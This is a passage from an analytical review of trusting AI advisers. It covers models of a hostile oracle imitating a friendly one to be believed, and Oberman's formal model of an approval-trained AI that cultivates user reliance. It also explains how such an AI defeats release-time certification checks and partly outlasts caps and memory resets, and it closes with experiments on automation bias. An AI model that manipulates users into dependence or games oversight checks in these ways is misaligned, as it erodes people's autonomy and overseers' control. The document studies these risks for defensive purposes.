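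Evidence that the oracle can withhold but can't fake protects the listener best. If the oracle can prove that a good plan is good, it will always do so, and she can treat the absence of proof as a sign that the plan is bad. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats this kind of evidence and cheap talk as opposite ends of a range, with advisers who can lie but lose something by doing so in the middle. The table applies the different assumptions to the same 100 plans.

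| What the oracle can do | Plans adopted | Bad plans adopted | Plans she judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no oracle) | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Say anything at no cost | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Withhold proof, but not fake it | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Follow a fixed rule that she knows | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Recommend everything while she believes it is truthful | 100 | 70 | 30 |

She has the same right to refuse in every row. In the cheap-talk row she refuses everything, so she isn't steered, but she also misses the 30 good plans.

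### When it makes sense to follow an adviser you distrust

Refusing all advice is a poor policy for someone who has little chance of succeeding alone. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* describes a player who may open one of N doors, with a prize behind only one of them. The oracle knows where the prize is, but it may be friendly or hostile, and a hostile oracle always names a wrong door. The player should follow the advice whenever the chance that the oracle is friendly exceeds 1/N.

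With ten doors and an oracle that is only 20% likely to be friendly, following the advice wins 20% of the time and choosing at random wins 10%, so the player does better by obeying an adviser that is probably an enemy. Similarly, a chess player who is almost certain to lose will take the oracle's move, and a patient might try an untested drug after every other treatment has failed. The paper's proposed experiments are meant to exclude such cases, since blind obedience teaches nothing about how to judge advice.

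Whether an oracle can earn trust depends on what a hostile one would have to give up to imitate it. In another game in the paper, the player opens two doors, one after the other, and the oracle gives advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle names the door with the great prize first. If the player finds that prize, she can trust the second piece of advice, because a hostile oracle would never lead her to the great prize to mislead her about the small one. This works as long as the initial chance that the oracle is friendly isn't too low.

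Suppose there is also a trap that goes off only if its door is the second one opened. The great prize is worth £1,000 and the trap costs £10,000. A hostile oracle will give up the £1,000 to be believed the second time. It can copy whatever a friendly oracle does to prove itself, so good advice in the first round no longer proves that an oracle is friendly.

The paper warns that practice with chess oracles wouldn't prepare people for an AI that could manipulate them into acting against their own interests. It also says that AI developers who outwit a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a far more capable system.

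### What refusal costs when the adviser is usually right

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. At these rates, a physician who always overruled the system would misdiagnose 47 more cases in every 100 than one who always followed it.

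The physician could try to overrule it only when it is wrong. Suppose she rejects a share H of its wrong diagnoses and a share F of its right ones, and uses her own diagnosis instead. Suppose also that she is right 36% of the time whether or not the system is. Each wrong diagnosis she rejects then gains 0.36 of a correct one on average, and each right diagnosis she rejects loses 0.64. Over 100 cases her vetoes change the number of correct diagnoses by

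17 × 0.36 × H − 83 × 0.64 × F.

This is positive only if H is more than about 8.7 times F. The original reviewer in the worked example near the start, who rejects 60% of bad recommendations and 10% of good ones, doesn't meet that threshold. Her vetoes would lower the number of correct diagnoses from 83 to about 81. Even if she rejected every wrong diagnosis and no right ones, the total would rise only to 89.

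On easier, more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Now H has to be only about 4.5 times F, and the same reviewer would raise the total from 80% to a little over 81%. She does better because the diagnosis she falls back on is more often right, although she is no better at spotting bad answers.

These calculations may overestimate the physician, because hard cases tend to be hard for everybody. If she could solve only 10% of the very hard cases that the system got wrong, H would have to be about 29 times F. But hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams, which the study didn't include, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Refusing the system's diagnosis in favour of a specialist's would therefore do less harm than these figures suggest.

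A person who knew only these accuracy rates would be sensible to defer on the very hard cases, even though that means accepting 17 wrong diagnoses in 100. But these rates measure ordinary errors and are weak evidence about an oracle with aims of its own.

### When reliance grows with use

These models all hold the listener's readiness to follow advice fixed, or let it change only as she reasons about the adviser. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, lets the advice itself change that readiness. Adam Oberman works at McGill University and at LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI. His example is a driver who starts using an app for directions. The app is usually right, so she stops checking it, and after a year she can't find the route without it. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the app.

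The model has two equations. One describes what happens in the world:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ) + εₜ D(xₜ, mₜ)

Here xₜ is the state of the world in round t and mₜ is the oracle's message. With probability 1 − εₜ the person does what she would have done anyway, and the state changes according to T₀. With probability εₜ she does what the message directs, and the state changes according to D. So εₜ measures reliance, from 0 for someone who ignores the oracle to 1 for someone who always obeys.

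The other equation describes how reliance changes:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

The number η(mₜ) measures how strongly a message builds reliance. Messages that flatter or encourage dependence have a high η. The factor 1 − εₜ makes reliance grow more slowly as it nears 1, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If ε is 0.20, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, the next value of ε is 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.208. If the oracle keeps sending messages with the same η, ε approaches η/(η + δ), which is one half when δ equals η.

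Oberman measures the person's power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the oracle says. He proves that this guarantee never rises as ε grows, if the oracle can recommend anything she might have done on her own. In his simplest example, she chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without the oracle, she always picks the hard task. If the oracle recommends the easy one, she can guarantee herself only 1 − ε per round.

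The guarantee shrinks even if the oracle gives good advice. If the oracle always recommended the hard task, she would keep getting 1 every round. But with ε = 0.6, if it started recommending the easy task, she would follow that advice 60% of the time.

### Answering or cultivating

Each round, the oracle chooses between a plain answer and a message that cultivates reliance. Its reward is the person's approval, which many developers use in training chatbots. A cultivating message is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so its content earns c less approval. The person adds αε of approval to either message, because people who already rely on the oracle question its answers less and rate them higher. Cultivating reliance therefore lowers approval by c now but raises it in later rounds.

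Whether a cultivating message is worthwhile for the oracle depends on how much weight it gives later rounds, measured by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.95, a unit of approval in the next round counts for 0.95 of a unit now. If reliance doesn't fade, one cultivating message to a person with no reliance raises approval by αη in every later round, which is worth αηγ/(1 − γ) now. This exceeds c if γ is above the patience threshold γ* = c/(αη + c). If reliance fades, the threshold rises to c/(αη + c(1 − δ)).

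If c = 0.1, α = 1 and η = 0.01, with no fading, the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.90, a message returns only 0.09, which is less than c, so the oracle never cultivates. At γ = 0.95, a message returns 0.19, so the oracle cultivates.

The oracle eventually stops sending cultivating messages, because each one adds less reliance as ε rises. Without fading, it stops when ε reaches 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ), which is about 0.47 here. In an unlimited relationship, it would send 64 cultivating messages in a row and give plain answers from then on. By that point, the person follows its advice almost half the time.

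The result is sensitive to how quickly reliance fades. If reliance faded by 5% per round, the patience threshold would be about 0.952, so an oracle with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate. Nobody has established these values for real chatbots, so the example shows what could happen but not how common it is.

### Why a check at deployment isn't enough

Oberman shows that if people hardly follow an oracle in tests before its release, certifying on that basis that no message can influence them much guarantees almost nothing. He considers a check that limits each message's effect on behaviour to the current level of reliance. Every message passes, because a person who follows advice 5% of the time can't have more than 5% of her behaviour redirected by one message. When reliance rises to 50%, so does the limit.

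Suppose the certificate records ε = 0 at release, and c, α and η have the values used above. Reliance will end up at about 47% if γ is 0.95, 90% if γ is 0.99, and 99% if γ is 0.999, although the certificate is the same in each case. A patient enough oracle will push the person's loss past any claimed limit short of losing everything, so no such limit can hold if it is based only on the starting level.

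A stricter limit on each message wouldn't solve this. An oracle can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person already planned to do, perhaps with a compliment on her judgement, and a test for changes in behaviour won't detect such a message. However, Oberman's theorem does not cover repeated checks. He leaves to other work the case where a company measures reliance every month and restricts the oracle when reliance rises.

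### Session length, caps and memory resets

Short sessions can remove the incentive to send cultivating messages, because the gains build up over later rounds. Suppose that reliance returns to zero after every session, and keep c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. A cultivating message in the first round loses 0.1 immediately and gains 0.01 in each later round. After discounting, the total gain is 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is too little to offset the loss, and 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is enough. The break-even length is 1 + ln(0.474)/ln(0.95), or about 15.6 rounds.

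The switch is sharp, but its effect is small in sessions just long enough to trigger it and grows with longer sessions. In 16 rounds, the oracle sends one cultivating message, which raises reliance to 1%. It doesn't send a second because the 14 rounds left would be too few to make it worthwhile. In 50 rounds, the best strategy is to open with 27 cultivating messages, which raise reliance to about 24%.

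A reset protects people less if they return already trusting the oracle, or if the oracle can build trust quickly. If a message could raise η to 0.1, reliance could reach 77% within a 15-round session. Short sessions remove one reward for sending such a message, but an oracle with some other reason to gain influence could still send it.

In the example, a reset returns the person's reliance to zero, but in practice, deleting a chatbot's memory of a conversation doesn't change the person's habits. If her trust carries over to the next session and the oracle is rewarded for approval there too, it can again gain more reward by cultivating her trust.

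A cap is a limit, enforced from outside the conversation, that keeps ε below a fixed level however long the relationship lasts. A hospital might require doctors to decide 19 cases out of 20 without the oracle. Oberman proves that the person's guarantee then falls by at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where each round is worth up to 1 to her. Her total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so this bound is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a cap of 5% gives a bound of 5 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.95, the same cap gives a bound of 20 out of a possible 20, which is no protection. The cap also leaves the oracle with a reason to encourage reliance up to the permitted level.

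Neither measure undoes harm that has already happened. Oberman imagines a world with a good state and an inescapable bad state, and an oracle that pushes toward the bad one every round. With a 5% cap, the chance of still being in the good state after 50 rounds is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. For example, a homeowner might reject 19 suggestions to sell her house, then follow the 20th and sell it. Resets don't prevent this either, because the oracle gets another chance in every session. Irreversible decisions seem to need a separate safeguard, such as a second person's signature.

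People's skills may also decline without use. The driver who deletes the app after a year returns ε to zero but still doesn't know the way. Oberman leaves this decline out of his calculations and says that neither caps nor resets would prevent it. He also points out that the people who set a cap may rely on AI themselves, so the cap might not stay fixed.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature. It reduces compliance to a single number, although a driver who always follows her app's directions might never take its advice about a mortgage. A company that capped average compliance across all subjects could fail to notice that users depend completely on the advice in one of them.

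The person in the model also never reasons from the advice; each time, she either obeys it or does what she had planned. A real driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who can use the messages in this way can guarantee herself at least as much as one who can't, so his results may overstate the loss. At ε = 1 the two are equally powerless, because neither acts on her own plan. He hasn't settled whether the reasoning person's guarantee falls steadily as ε rises from 0 to 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow's listener always reasons from what she hears, so real people probably fall between the two models.

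Bad advice also doesn't reduce reliance in these equations. Reliance depends only on the messages and on time, so a driver whose app sends her into a river trusts it as much the next day as if it had taken her home. If people notice bad results and blame the oracle for them, reliance should grow more slowly than the model predicts, and could fall. Experiments can test this by measuring trust before and after mistakes. The effect will be smaller where people never learn that the advice was wrong.

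## Why people over-trust automated advice: research before chatbots

Oberman's driver trusts her app as much after a wrong turn as before it. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether real people behave this way, using cockpit warning systems. Later researchers ran similar tests with robots and medical software. People went along with many of the machines' mistakes. But in other experiments, they gave up on a good algorithm after seeing it make a few mistakes.

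Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they act on a wrong prompt, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. They make omission errors when they miss something the system didn't flag, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure. An oracle can cause both. A patient might take a wrong drug that it recommends, or never ask about a side effect that it left out. The right to reject an answer helps only with the wrong drug, because the patient has no advice to reject when the oracle leaves something out.

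### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. During the session, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

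Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), though the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still improved their overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would do more harm than good. This estimate treats all events as equally important, but one missed engine fire can matter more than many missed radio calls.

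The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable. But those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then asked whether people see contrary evidence and discount it, or never look for it. Participants read three scenarios, about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant. They learned how reliable the computer and the gauges each were and saw both readings side by side, and automation bias disappeared. In the aircraft scenario, people followed whichever source was more reliable. In the nuclear scenario, they leaned toward whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor, especially if leaving it on might endanger the public. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges. However, reading a scenario is much easier than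 flying, because nothing else competes for the reader's attention.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They thought commission errors came partly from neglecting other information and partly from believing that the aid had better judgement. The written scenarios had not revealed this belief.

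Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found, however, that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected readings that had not been there. Reviewers whose employer asks whether they checked an answer could therefore sincerely say yes when they had not.

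### Why experts and teams are affected too

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and traced both errors to attention. People with several tasks can't attend fully to all of them, so they tend to neglect the one a machine seems to be handling. In experiments that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, people who had other tasks to do missed many failures of an automated engine monitor, while people who had only the monitor to watch caught nearly all of them.

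The bias therefore comes partly from automation's good performance, because people who use a system that is nearly always right mostly learn that they didn't need to check it. This helps explain why Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and why practice didn't eliminate it.

Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce errors. Among 144 students who worked either alone or in pairs, the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. One possible reason is that people make less effort when they share a task. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. The co-pilots in Skitka's pairs also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so neither person was free to watch the gauges. Two reviewers with the same aid and the same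 heavy workload may well miss the same things.

Telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no measurable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. Someone who knows about commission errors can double-check each prompt, but avoiding omission errors requires watching everything all the time.

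### Following a faulty robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen make mistakes. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. Volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing toward an exit at the back of the building instead of the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

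The main experiment had 26 participants, 13 of whom had seen the robot take the roundabout route. All 26 followed it, according to slides by a co-author, Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. The researchers then tried to discourage another 16 volunteers from following the robot. Some saw it stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. Others saw it point toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. That means 11 of the last 16 still followed it.

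These people may not have trusted the robot with their lives. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including that the volunteers knew they were in no danger, or thought the experiment required them to follow. Wagner's slides report that the volunteers rated the emergency low on realism, and that few of them noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Those who didn't notice the sign never weighed it against the robot's directions, just as many of Skitka's students never looked at the gauges.

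A similar test on a computer gave a different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had online workers find their way out of two virtual mazes, choosing before each one whether to use a robot guide. When the robot took a long route or failed to find the exit, reported trust in it fell by 53%, and people who distrusted it usually declined its help in the second maze. The online workers could consider that choice calmly beforehand, whereas the volunteers in the smoky corridor had to decide on the spot with an alarm sounding.

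Some people suspect a robot and comply anyway. Wagner describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in.

### Radiologists and planted errors

Radiologists ought to be good at rejecting bad advice, because they have years of training and can examine the scan themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

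| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped them, but they still gave the wrong category to more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions. The study doesn't measure how much harm the bad suggestions did, because it compares them with good ones, and some radiologists probably did well in the first column because the suggestion helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

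In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the English breast screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported the results in July 2026. In the 14 cancer cases that the AI missed, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that the readers looked at these scans slightly less when they had the AI, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account.

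False alarms did not mislead these readers. Of the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, they cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. A flag gives the reader a particular spot to examine and perhaps dismiss, which the reader doesn't get when the AI misses a cancer. But less experienced doctors may accept the flag. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without the false alarms.

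Forming an opinion before seeing an AI's answer does little to protect a doctor from wrong AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw the advice first. When they made their own assessment first, they switched to the wrong answer in 33.9% of cases.

Researchers included far more AI errors in these experiments than a good system would make, so that they could study the errors. The results therefore do not mean that hospitals should remove the AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists who read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, were more accurate on average with AI support than without it.

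### When people reject good algorithms

*Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) found that people can also trust automated advice too little. In several experiments, participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster to predict how well business students would do, and could earn money if the forecasts were accurate. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how each one turned out were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, and did so faster than with a person who made similar ones.

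Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) reached a different result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 140 pounds, receives advice of 160 and settles on 150 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. People gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

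These results are compatible, mainly because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. People who don't know an algorithm's record seem to assume it will be good at estimating numbers. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals who made forecasts for a living. They discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

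Deciding whether to use a system is also different from checking each of its answers. Dietvorst's participants made one explicit choice after studying the model's record, whereas a radiologist makes a long series of quick judgements and seldom learns the same day which suggestions were wrong. Someone could refuse to use a system that had made an embarrassing mistake and still miss the errors of one she had accepted. Aversion therefore offers some protection against an oracle, but mainly when people can see its errors.

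Doctors can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two readers assessed each scan, and the first was either an AI or a person. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if the first was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found.

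### Do people and AI do better together?

If people could reliably accept an AI's good answers and reject its bad ones, the pair would do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner alone, or at about the 41st percentile of that partner's results if scores follow a normal curve. They scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working without AI. So the AI usually helped the person, but giving the person the final say often wasted some of what the AI could do.

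How well people and AI did together depended on which was better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% (little better than guessing), and the two together 69%, so people would have done better by always following the AI. In a bird identification task, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, being able to reject an oracle's advice helps most on questions that people can already answer well, but they mostly consult an oracle about questions that they can't.

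The average covers very different tasks. Pairing tended to reduce performance on decisions, such as diagnoses, and worked better for creating content. The average also doesn't measure protection against rare disasters. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy might still stop the one answer that would have killed someone. But the result is evidence against assuming that the person and the AI will catch each other's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, says that recent studies cast doubt on this assumption in radiology.

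### Systems that couldn't argue back

The aids in most of these experiments gave only a fixed prompt. A student who doubted an instruction to press a button could look at the gauge, and the aid could not explain why the gauge might be misleading. A chatbot can answer an objection, and its answer may be wrong but convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

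The experiments gave people better evidence than an oracle's users often have. Skitka's gauges were always right, and Dratsch's radiologists had the scan in front of them. The wrong advice also came at arbitrary moments, so participants' error rates may understate the danger from an oracle that chooses when to give wrong advice.

In a virtual evacuation run by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, a robot that had taken a roundabout route apologized, promised to do better or offered an excuse, such as having the wrong map. Apologies and promises could restore trust, but the timing mattered. In one comparison on Wagner's slides, trust was about 23% when the message came early and about 70% when it came late. Each message was a short scripted statement, and the robot couldn't reply if the person still had doubts.

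## Experiments where the AI is wrong and people may ignore it

Recent experiments have tested how people respond when a chatbot gives a wrong answer and can argue for it, but people can easily ignore it. In most of these experiments, participants face no smoke, competing tasks or pressure from a boss to avoid delays. Those who accept a wrong answer under these conditions may have missed the error, or they may have doubted the answer and accepted it anyway.

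*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some of them could put each question to an AI, which was wrong almost every time. All participants could say "I don't know" at any time, which is the simplest way to refuse the AI's advice.

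In Study 1a, people without the AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, declining to answer because they didn't know enough. People who could consult the AI suspended judgment on only 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with recorded wrong answers. The gap grew, with people suspending judgment on 44% of the questions without access to these answers and 3% with access. The researchers counted a blank as suspending judgment, but a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer.

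Three larger studies tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". Study 3 reminded them of this rule at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Study | Payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
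|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (unrequested advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (unrequested advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid part of Study 3, people with the AI gave fewer correct answers and said "I don't know" less often. Out of every 100 questions, people without the AI got 28 right and 40 wrong, and said "I don't know" to 32. People with the AI got 11 right and 87 wrong, and said "I don't know" to 2. The 47 extra errors correspond to 30 questions that people would otherwise have declined to answer and 17 that they would otherwise have got right.

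### What payment changed

Under the payment rule, saying "I don't know" loses nothing, and answering makes sense only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. In the paid part of Study 3, people with the AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right. At that rate they lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without the AI.

Payment did reduce reliance on the AI. In Study 3, paid participants asked for its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants. The researchers predicted that access to an AI would weaken the effect of payment on suspending judgment, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies. Payment had a small effect whether or not participants had access to the AI, while that access had a large effect in both the paid and unpaid groups.

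Unsurprisingly, showing the advice unasked made little difference to how often people said "I don't know", since unpaid participants in the earlier studies had asked for advice on about nine questions in ten. But Study 4 helps explain how payment works. Everyone with the AI saw its answer, so payment couldn't improve accuracy by making people ask less often. Correct answers still doubled with payment, from 7% to 14%, which suggests that some people rejected wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

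Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity. The confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it among unpaid participants, and 37.7 and 73.5 among paid participants. Under this payment rule, a person who is nearly 75% sure of an answer should give it. Most of these people seem to have had few doubts about the AI, so they probably weren't suppressing any.

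### Why the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong

It is sensible to follow an AI that is usually right, so people may stop saying "I don't know" simply because they now have a good source. To rule out this explanation, the researchers needed questions the AI couldn't help with, so they asked about visual details that people rarely write about online. Language models learn largely from online text and tend to make up such details. The experiments used a model called Step 3.5 Flash. More advanced models, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the question about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often answered the other questions correctly.

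The experiments therefore can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. They also don't show that the participants were foolish to rely on the AI. Someone who had found chatbots reliable on other subjects had some reason to expect a good answer about a film. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, participants who copied the same share of its answers would have scored far better than people without it.

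Nobody has tested whether people suspend judgment as rarely when the AI is usually right. They might do so even less often, because good answers would give them less reason to doubt the AI. The questions were also all about films, with only 10 cents at stake, so doctors or investors might behave differently.

Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar pattern, which they call "cognitive surrender", in experiments that secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither payment nor time pressure eliminated this. But Shaw and Nave didn't measure how often people declined to answer, so we can't tell from their results whether the AI's answer replaced an "I don't know" or an answer the person would otherwise have given.

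### When the evidence is one click away

An answer about a film is hard to check without finding the film. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) made checking much easier in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They gave 917 people three rounds of questions about news and history videos, covering the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each video lasted at most five minutes and was on the same screen as the questions. Some participants had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant that had processed them.

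In the third round, the researchers silently replaced some participants' assistant with one that gave plausible but wrong answers. These participants answered 45% of the questions on videos under a minute long, and 60% of those on longer videos, without watching the relevant part. They got only about 20% of those answers right. They did much better when they had watched the relevant part, and on the longer videos they were then right about 81% of the time, only five points below people who had no AI. Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with, but seeing the evidence probably protected them too.

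Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one. Most people who accepted the false answers apparently didn't suspect them, and they hadn't looked at the evidence that would have given them reason for doubt. Skitka's students made the same mistake when they failed to check their gauges.

A few people did become suspicious. On the short videos, the share of questions on which people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part rose from 7.9% with the helpful assistant to 15.7% with the deceiving one. On the longer videos, it rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. But between the first round and the third, the share of questions on which people went straight to the AI and skipped the evidence also rose, by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. No group started with the deceiving assistant, so the experiment can't show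 how much the two helpful rounds contributed to the damage.

An AI's explanation gives users some reasoning to examine, but it can also mislead them, so it may be a poor substitute for checking the source. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. The students' confidence also did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

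If correct explanations really didn't help these students, any risk of misleading ones would be a reason to leave explanations out. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and experienced doctors have more knowledge to check an explanation against. The result still weakens one argument for letting an oracle explain itself, which is that people who see its reasoning will be better able to reject a bad answer.

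### Do people learn which adviser to trust?

Someone who uses an oracle for months might learn from its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from an assistant's mistakes over five conversations.

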